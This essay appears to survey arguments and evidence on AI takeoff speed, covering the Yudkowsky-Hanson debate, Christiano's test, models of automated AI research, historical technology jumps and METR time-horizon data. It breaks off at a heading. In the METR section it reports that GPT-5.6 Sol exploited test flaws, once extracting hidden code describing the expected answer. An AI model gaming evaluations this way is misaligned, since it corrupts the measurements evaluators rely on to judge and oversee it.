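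*Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. One participant in the discussion found the case for a fast takeoff weak. Bostrom's main reasons to expect low recalcitrance, or little resistance to improvement, were "overhangs", stocks of spare computing power or written knowledge that a new system could exploit at once. These can speed up progress only once, and the participant thought AI developers had probably used them up already. The case for a fast takeoff therefore has to rest on a huge rise in effort, which AI systems doing AI research might supply.

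Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A system can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The process takes off or dies out depending on how much additional thinking the system gets back and whether it can reinvest that too. As evidence from human evolution, Yudkowsky cited the steady growth of our ancestors' brains, which he read as a sign that extra brain tissue had become more and more worthwhile, presumably because better wiring made better use of it.

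Yudkowsky also argued from evolution that the first AGI might arrive suddenly. He wrote in 2021 that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. Natural selection added relatively few genes between ape and human, and it never selected anyone for nuclear engineering, yet people can build nuclear power plants. He concluded that a small change in design can open up many fields at once. AI researchers might find such a change, and their previous system would then be a poor guide to the next one.

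### Many parts and many teams

Yudkowsky's main early opponent was the economist Robin Hanson. They debated "foom", their word for a takeoff in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest of the world. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to their 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

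Hanson thought of intelligence as a messy collection of many parts, including a great deal of specific knowledge. A team with a brilliant new idea would improve some of the parts but would still need all the others, which would be cheaper to buy or copy than to reinvent. Rivals would copy the new idea as well. Hanson expected AI to make growth much faster, as farming and industry had done before, but he expected the acceleration to spread through an economy of trading firms rather than happen inside one machine in somebody's basement.

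Yudkowsky replied that economic history is the wrong evidence because human brains of roughly the same design produced all of it. Nobody has experience of a mind that can read its own source code, copy itself and test changes on the copies. Hanson distrusted this reply because it relied on recursive self-improvement, a new concept that nobody had checked against data. Economies also use their products to make better products, yet they have grown at a few percent a year.

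AI progress since then has not fully vindicated either of them. Modern models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and several companies have built very similar ones, much as Hanson would have expected. But a single, fairly simple design has worked for translation, programming and mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view of intelligence better than Hanson's. Yudkowsky has also acknowledged that AI became general faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. This counts against his own case for a sudden first AGI, because general but mediocre systems were on sale years before any machine could improve itself.

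### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revived the case for gradual arrival with a simpler argument. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military abilities almost as great as an incredibly intelligent AI would. Incredibly intelligent AI would therefore appear in a world that its predecessors had already made very strange. Christiano thought years would likely pass between AI that could produce 50 percent annual growth and AI that could produce 100 percent.

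He also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, a more familiar rate, doubling takes about 23 years. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Suppose output rises from 100 to 109 over three years and reaches 218 in the fourth. It has more than doubled in four years, but only because it doubled in the last one, so the takeoff is fast. If output had instead grown by 19 percent in each of the four years and doubled in the fifth, the takeoff would have been slow.

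"Slow" is a misleading name for such a world, since a four-year doubling would be faster than anything in economic history and would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, an online essay, argues that a smooth takeoff may also reach superintelligence sooner than a jumpy one, because better AI is available to help with the work along the way. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

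Yudkowsky agreed there would be precursors but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost working but produced no useful power. He asked which company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's value. He also thought regulation would keep weaker AI from affecting economic output much, since a machine that designs a vaccine in an hour changes little if approval still takes months. He mainly expected output to grow by about 5 percent a year until a superintelligence killed everyone.

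Christiano responded to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution selected them for survival in the forest, not for economic usefulness, so it makes sense that usefulness increased suddenly when humans appeared. AI companies work directly on usefulness, and qualities that engineers target tend to improve steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the sudden increase still shows what is possible. If evolution could happen to produce a design that generalizes so widely, then such designs exist, even if companies prefer steady progress.

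Christiano's argument is convincing about commercial incentives, since a company that can sell a slightly worse AGI usually will. It is weaker about effects, because some tasks have no value until a machine can do all of them. His test also mixes the pace of AI progress with the pace of adoption. Suppose AI improves in small, regular steps from 2027 to 2033, but businesses adopt it slowly, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect. If a superintelligence then doubles output in one year, that counts as a fast takeoff by his test, even though AI improved gradually.

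### The mathematics of the feedback loop

In the research feedback loop, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The loop speeds up or slows down depending on how much more research better AI does each month and how much harder new ideas become to find.

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. Let C be all the research done so far. Suppose that efficiency grows as C to some power r, and that AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to A. With suitable units, that gives

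$$A = C^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = A$$

To double A, the company has to multiply C by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the time it needs changes by the factor

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but with twice the research capacity, it takes only about 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, so it takes twice as long even with twice the capacity. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

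| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | About 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | About 510 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With r = 2, they take less than two years, and even infinitely many would take only 20.5 months, because the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Full automation is not enough for an explosion, because with r = 0.5 progress becomes very slow even though AI does all the research.

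This very simple model assumes that AI has taken over all the research, that twice as many AI researchers produce twice as much, and that they never wait for chips, data or the end of an experiment. It keeps r constant, although efficiency must eventually reach a physical limit. It also treats a thousand mediocre researchers as equal to one group with a thousand times the output, although a problem may need one genius. Ord calls this kind of model a "labour explosion" because it describes a growing amount of AI work but no rise in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

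### What the estimates of r show

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used a version of the model that does not assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as much:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here E is the amount of research labor, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much more a larger group of researchers produces. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. Once AI does all the work, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, which matches the earlier formula when λ is 1.

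Chan and colleagues used estimates that the researchers Ho and Whitfill had made from the history of three branches of AI. The central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. Across the three branches, λ averaged 1.40 and β averaged 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks.

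The estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter. For two of the three branches, the range that Ho and Whitfill considered plausible extends below 1, where progress fades. The average λ of 1.40 is also unusually high. It implies that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much, whereas economists who use this equation normally keep λ at 1 or below because people duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the doubling time would not shorten. A new fit to the data might change β too, but the dramatic result clearly depends on a value of λ that many economists would question.

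Chan and colleagues name other possible errors, in both directions. Companies were also buying far more computing power during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, and if some of the apparent gains from research came from that, the true r would be lower. But the estimates mostly leave out post-training and better tools for using a model, so the true r might be higher. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting the people who published papers, which misses anyone in a neighboring field whose ideas helped.

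*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concluded from an earlier set of estimates that the returns to software research might be high enough for hyperbolic growth, the kind that heads toward a singularity, but that the evidence was inconclusive. It recommended preparing for the possibility anyway. That seems right, because researchers have measured these returns only roughly and it matters so much whether they are above or below 1.

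### Davidson's model of 2023 and its successors

Tom Davidson designed his 2023 model to describe the whole takeoff, including the years when AI does only some of the work. He measured an AI system by the "effective compute" used to train it, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In the model, more effective compute lets AI do more of the tasks in the economy.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe several feedback loops. When AI does more tasks, it earns more money and attracts more investment, which pays for larger training runs. It also helps design better hardware, which makes computing power cheaper. Because each loop strengthens the others, Davidson's model produces rapid change without requiring a sudden insight.

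*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The essay compares this progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

The three-year figure was the middle of a wide range. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson assumed that AGI would arrive by 2100 and estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He gave a 10 percent chance that this would take less than three months, a 25 percent chance that it would take less than a year, and an 80 percent chance that it would take less than ten years. He also expected AI to automate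 AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time it could do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks, it would be doing more than 20 percent of the research.

The choice of starting point therefore matters. When Davidson measured takeoff from the moment AI could do 20 percent of AI research until it could do all of it, his estimate of the chance that takeoff would last less than a year fell from 25 to 10 percent. It fell because he started counting earlier, before AI research had sped up as much, and not because he had changed his mind about the technology.

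The model is now mainly of historical interest, because later work has concentrated on software. A company can start using a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) leaves out hardware and partial automation and starts with AI that can do all AI research. It focuses on how much research speeds up at first, on r, and on how far software is from the limits of efficiency. That last factor limits how big the explosion can be. If software can become only a thousand times more efficient, the process with r = 2 stops after ten doublings, however fast efficiency is growing by then.

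### Computing power and experiment time

Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much of it as current ones. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a model that works at a small scale may fail at a large one. If useful tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they would reduce the computing power each test needs but also raise the scale at which ideas need testing.

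If small tests remain informative, the shortage matters much less. AI developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and millions of AI researchers might find better ways to do so. Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody has the data to decide between these possibilities. The supply of training data is a similar problem. AI can generate its own practice material in programming, where a computer checks the answer quickly, but in biology it may have to wait for a laboratory experiment.

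Work that AI can't do limits the pace of research more as the rest speeds up. Suppose AI instantly does the work that used to take 90 percent of a project's time. People still need as long as before for the remaining 10 percent, so the project goes at most ten times faster. At 99 percent, the limit is a hundred times. Automating the last few tasks therefore increases the pace more than automating all the earlier ones, although a company might find a way to do without those last tasks.

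The biggest change to the theory in 2026 has come from treating time as a constraint. The equations above treat progress as continuous, but a company has to finish a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time". A large training run can last three months or more, and adding more AI researchers cannot make it instantaneous.

Ord proved that no singularity is possible if the generation time stays above some minimum. If each generation takes six months and squares the previous score, a score of 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256, and reaches 65,536 after two years. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the score is finite on every date because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. The score can reach infinity only if the generations shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite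 time. In an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, computer speeds double in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and the infinite series is over after four years. Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers can bring the generation time anywhere near zero.

He therefore expects AI to improve at the pace of human research at first. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over the work and shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, he expects growth to settle at a constant but very high rate, and later to level off as the technology approaches its limits. This path has no singularity, but it is still dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, the world would still get a decade of progress each year.

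Ord also warns against reading too much into one rising curve. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It could become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks tested. But that system might still be bad at learning from experience or at creative work, so even an infinite time horizon would not show that it was AGI.

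Companies may be able to avoid some of the delays, for example by repeatedly improving a finished model through post-training instead of waiting for another large training run. Anthropic has measured some acceleration of its own work. Chan and colleagues judge that as of September 2026 the gains were still too small for an explosion, although newer systems were probably getting close. They think an explosion is consistent with the evidence. The case for one is much stronger than it was in 1965, but it still depends on several quantities that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

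### A smooth loop seen from outside

Progress from a feedback loop can be smooth inside a laboratory but look sudden to everyone else. Suppose r = 2, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and the company releases its latest system every six months. The first release is twice as efficient as the starting system, the second is about three times as efficient as the first, and the third is nearly twelve times as efficient as the second. Customers used to improvements of two or three times would reasonably call the third release a breakthrough, even though progress inside the company had no jumps.

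The effect is larger if a company keeps its models to itself. Chan and colleagues point out that the systems most useful for AI research are used inside the company first, so a lot of automation could happen before outsiders know about it. If the company in the example skipped its second release, customers would see a single improvement of about 34 times. Competitors would also seem to fall further behind. A rival that stays six months behind has half the leader's efficiency at month 6 and about one twelfth at month 18.

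These arguments don't require the first AGI to arrive suddenly. In Davidson's model, AI takes over the economy's tasks one after another and only then becomes far better than people. The loop can even start before any system meets most definitions of AGI, because it needs only a system that is good at AI research. That research is done mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, so a system with poor vision and no social skills might be enough. It could help build successors without those weaknesses, and AGI would then arrive partway through the takeoff as one release among several.

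AGI could also arrive suddenly and then improve slowly. Suppose that in 2032 a single insight turns a mediocre system into one that matches people at everything, but r is only 0.5. The new system takes over AI research and doubles software efficiency in six months. Each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the fifth takes eight years. AGI's arrival would be a single event, but superintelligence might still be decades away.

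## Jumps in past technologies and in AI test scores

To judge whether the first AGI will arrive suddenly, a forecaster needs to know how often technologies jump. People who expect a sudden arrival often point to the human brain or the nuclear reactor, but they chose those examples because they were sudden. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked through the records of past technologies, from pyramids to superconductors, to see how often jumps had happened. It first published results in 2015 and substantially updated them in April 2020.

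### Measuring a jump in years

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the researchers measured each step by how long it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, somebody reaches 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years at the old rate, and only five years have passed, so the new record came 95 years early. In general,

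$$D = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}}{r} - \Delta t$$

where D is the size of the discontinuity in years, the x's are the new and old records, r is the earlier progress per year and Δt is the time between the records. For a trend that grows exponentially, the same calculation works with the logarithms of the records.

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, subtracting the elapsed time, Δt, means that the discontinuity is zero if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress comes at once. By the same logic, an AI company that releases nothing for a year and then releases a model with a year's worth of improvement has stayed on trend.

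The researchers counted a jump as large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and as robust if it clearly departed from an established trend. They required a clear departure because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through scattered data. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, from 63 events. Only ten of those events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump.

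### A plane, a bomb and a giant ship

One of the ten was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when a modified bomber made the crossing at around four times their record speed. AI Impacts put the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. But planes had been improving gradually too. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that they could not compete for this record until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they were far faster than ships. Anyone following the speed and range of planes could have foreseen the jump, though it would have surprised someone who followed only Atlantic crossings.

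Nuclear weapons increased explosive power per kilogram by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Chemical explosives had taken roughly a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the bombs were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak.

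*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, by AI Impacts, attributes the atomic bomb's jump in explosive power to a switch to an energy source on a completely different scale, with no sources in between. It rejects the explanation that the jump came from critical mass, the amount of uranium below which a chain reaction dies out. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress, at the earlier rate, every year. AI Impacts saw no obvious equivalent in AI. Yudkowsky, in his argument from the chimpanzee brain, in effect claims that there is one.

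The third example shows how much a jump depends on what people expected beforehand. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been following a hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. By that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The ship lost money for years, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

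### What base rate this gives

AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, so its figures are at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. The researchers began with about ninety suggested developments that might have been abrupt and dropped many for lack of data. They also chose the measure for each area. The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump of more than 2,000 years for a 140-character message, but a text of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

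Even with a perfect sample, a forecaster would have to choose between two very different rates. On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1 percent per decade, but such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of progress in the data. The yearly rate suits a technology that improves as slowly as ships or bridges did, while the share of progress is probably the better guide for a field that goes through many doublings in a decade.

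The study included two trends from AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. The best chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018, and the largest deviation Grace mentions is four years. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years. Chess and image recognition are narrow abilities, so the trends are weak evidence about a system that is supposed to be general.

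Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a change in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. In superconductors, for example, a material discovered in 1987 put the temperature record 140 years ahead of its trend, and the record then rose about fourteen times as fast as before. She described the pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, the faster progress that follows a jump may be the most important thing about it.

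### METR's time horizon

The same measure needs an AI trend that is long and has no ceiling. Most benchmarks stop at 100 percent, but METR's time horizon is in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of how long the successful attempts last. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and relies on estimates. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

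$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

P(t) is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is half, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the AI has an 80 percent chance on two-hour tasks, 50 percent on eight-hour tasks and 20 percent on 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with half of every two-hour job. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes in one set of measurements. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are like new hires who have never seen the project, so an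 experienced employee would finish sooner.

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used a larger set of tasks to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. The long-run pace hardly changed, but recent progress looked faster.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
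|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered METR's estimate for one early version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. This made the line between them steeper, although the models were the same. But the original tasks had already shown a speedup since 2024, so the revision strengthened an existing pattern.

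### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails, but few of its tasks are long enough. The revised set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks take 16 hours or more.

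The readings became very uncertain as models reached this range. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55. METR researcher David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy," and METR now warns that readings above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

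Small decisions in the analysis also matter more for models with the longest horizons. When METR corrected a statistical error in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less, according to its note on modeling assumptions (METR, 2026). In June, METR (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored such cheating.

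The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the growth rate as well. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it.

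METR published a new set with much longer tasks on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

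The update also included work that needs judgment, and there the models did worse. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. They also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

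Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI had measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so under exponential growth at the current pace it amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is more damaging to the forecasts, because the delay will keep getting longer if the slower growth continues.

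### How large the AI jumps have been

The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was one of the most striking in METR's data. The estimated horizon rose from 5.3 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, or 1.2 doublings. That much progress would take seven and a half months at the long-run pace, so Opus 4.6 was five months early. At the pace since 2024, it was only one month early. Even if its true horizon was 66 hours, the top of the range, it was less than two years ahead of the long-run trend.

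None of this comes near the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump, but that threshold makes little sense for a field that moves so fast. Ten years at the long-run pace is more than 18 doublings, or about a 400,000-fold improvement. To qualify, the successor to a model with a five-hour horizon would have to complete tasks that take one person a thousand years of full-time work. AI Impacts would not count a one-year jump, even though it could matter enormously.

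Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. If so, benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, which undermines attempts to measure jumps. Converting scores into years of progress doesn't solve the problem, because the number of years still depends on the scale. Suppose a time horizon doubles every year from 1 hour to 8, then reaches 16 the following year. Someone who expected doubling would see no jump in that last year, while someone who expected the same number of extra hours each year would see 3.4 years of progress. Doubling is the better expectation for METR's data because it has predicted new models' results better, but this pattern in test results may not hold for ability in general.

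### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) uses four measures of AI progress: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on the programming test WeirdML V2, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which represents a constant rate of progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. The other six curves allowed progress to speed up in various ways, and one of them was a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity on a definite date.

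A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers tested each curve on scores not used to fit it. They fitted the curve to the scores up to a given date, compared its predictions with the scores from the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test. They also repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which alone can look like faster progress.

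Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of separate lines predicted them best overall. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Grace had noticed the same combination in older technologies. The jump reached the public through a series of products, beginning in 2024.

Epoch AI could not determine what caused the change, because companies started using more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and written-out reasoning within the same few months. Several of the curves that keep accelerating also predicted individual measures well, so the data don't show whether this was a single change of pace or the beginning of the runaway growth that some theorists expect.

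WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The researchers also had only about a year of its scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by reward. That makes the finding weaker evidence about AGI, which needs abilities that are harder to score. METR's results on judgment suggest that the same limit still applied in November.

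### Why smooth progress can produce abrupt scores

Suppose a task has ten steps, and any mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Reliability per step | Success on ten steps | Number of steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |
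| 0.999 | 99% | 693 |

The first three models would score 80, 90 and 99 percent on a test that marks each step separately, but 11, 35 and 90 percent on one that marks only the finished task. Somebody who saw only the second set of scores would say that the models had gone from useless to dependable, although their accuracy on each step had improved steadily.

The last column also helps to explain the time horizon, the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. If developers halve the error rate every few months, the horizon doubles at the same pace. Real agents can also notice a mistake and go back, which makes the arithmetic more favorable to them.

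A dispute over "emergent abilities" in 2022 and 2023 was about this effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. In one of the paper's examples, successively larger versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right until the version with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), which did much better. If AI often gained abilities this way, it would be hard to predict what the next release could do.

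Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring had caused the jumps. The arithmetic tests gave an answer full marks if every digit was right and none otherwise. When they counted the wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made older image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule.

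Some jumps remained in later work. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked how well models predicted text during training. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then they improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. From these models, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

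Many apparent jumps in AI test scores come from the scoring method, though some don't, and researchers can forecast a few jumps shortly before they happen. An all-or-nothing score can still be the right one, because a customer has no use for a tax return in which only nine out of ten figures are correct. In such work, AI becomes useful suddenly even if its skill grows gradually, just as planes gained speed for years before they could cross the ocean.

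### FrontierMath from 5 to 98 percent

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds up to 98. Anyone who checked only on those two dates would have concluded that AI had suddenly mastered research-level mathematics.

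Several releases filled the gap. The record had reached 19 percent by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31. Uneven steps like these are what steady improvement should produce. To build its mathematics index, Epoch AI assumed that a model's chance of answering a question follows another S-shaped curve:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal e^(a(θ − b)), so equal gains in ability multiply the odds by the same factor. Suppose all the questions are equally difficult and each release triples the odds. Starting from 5 percent, the next six releases score 14, 32, 59, 81, 93 and 97.5 percent. The third release gains 27 points and the sixth gains fewer than 5, although ability rose by the same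 amount each time.

The real odds grew even faster than that example suggests, doubling about every two months until January 2026 and about every five weeks after that. The comparison is rough because Astra took a revised version of the test. Progress in mathematics seems to have sped up, but much of the apparent jump in the headline numbers comes from the shape of the curve. The benchmark can no longer measure much further progress, since a model far better than Astra could gain only two points.

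Astra's release was a modest step on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a rise of almost 18 points a year. At that rate, the four points between Sol and Astra equal a little under three months of progress, and the two models came out about ten weeks apart. By AI Impacts' measure, Astra, which OpenAI introduced with talk of AGI, was therefore about two weeks ahead of the earlier trend.

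### The jump of early 2026

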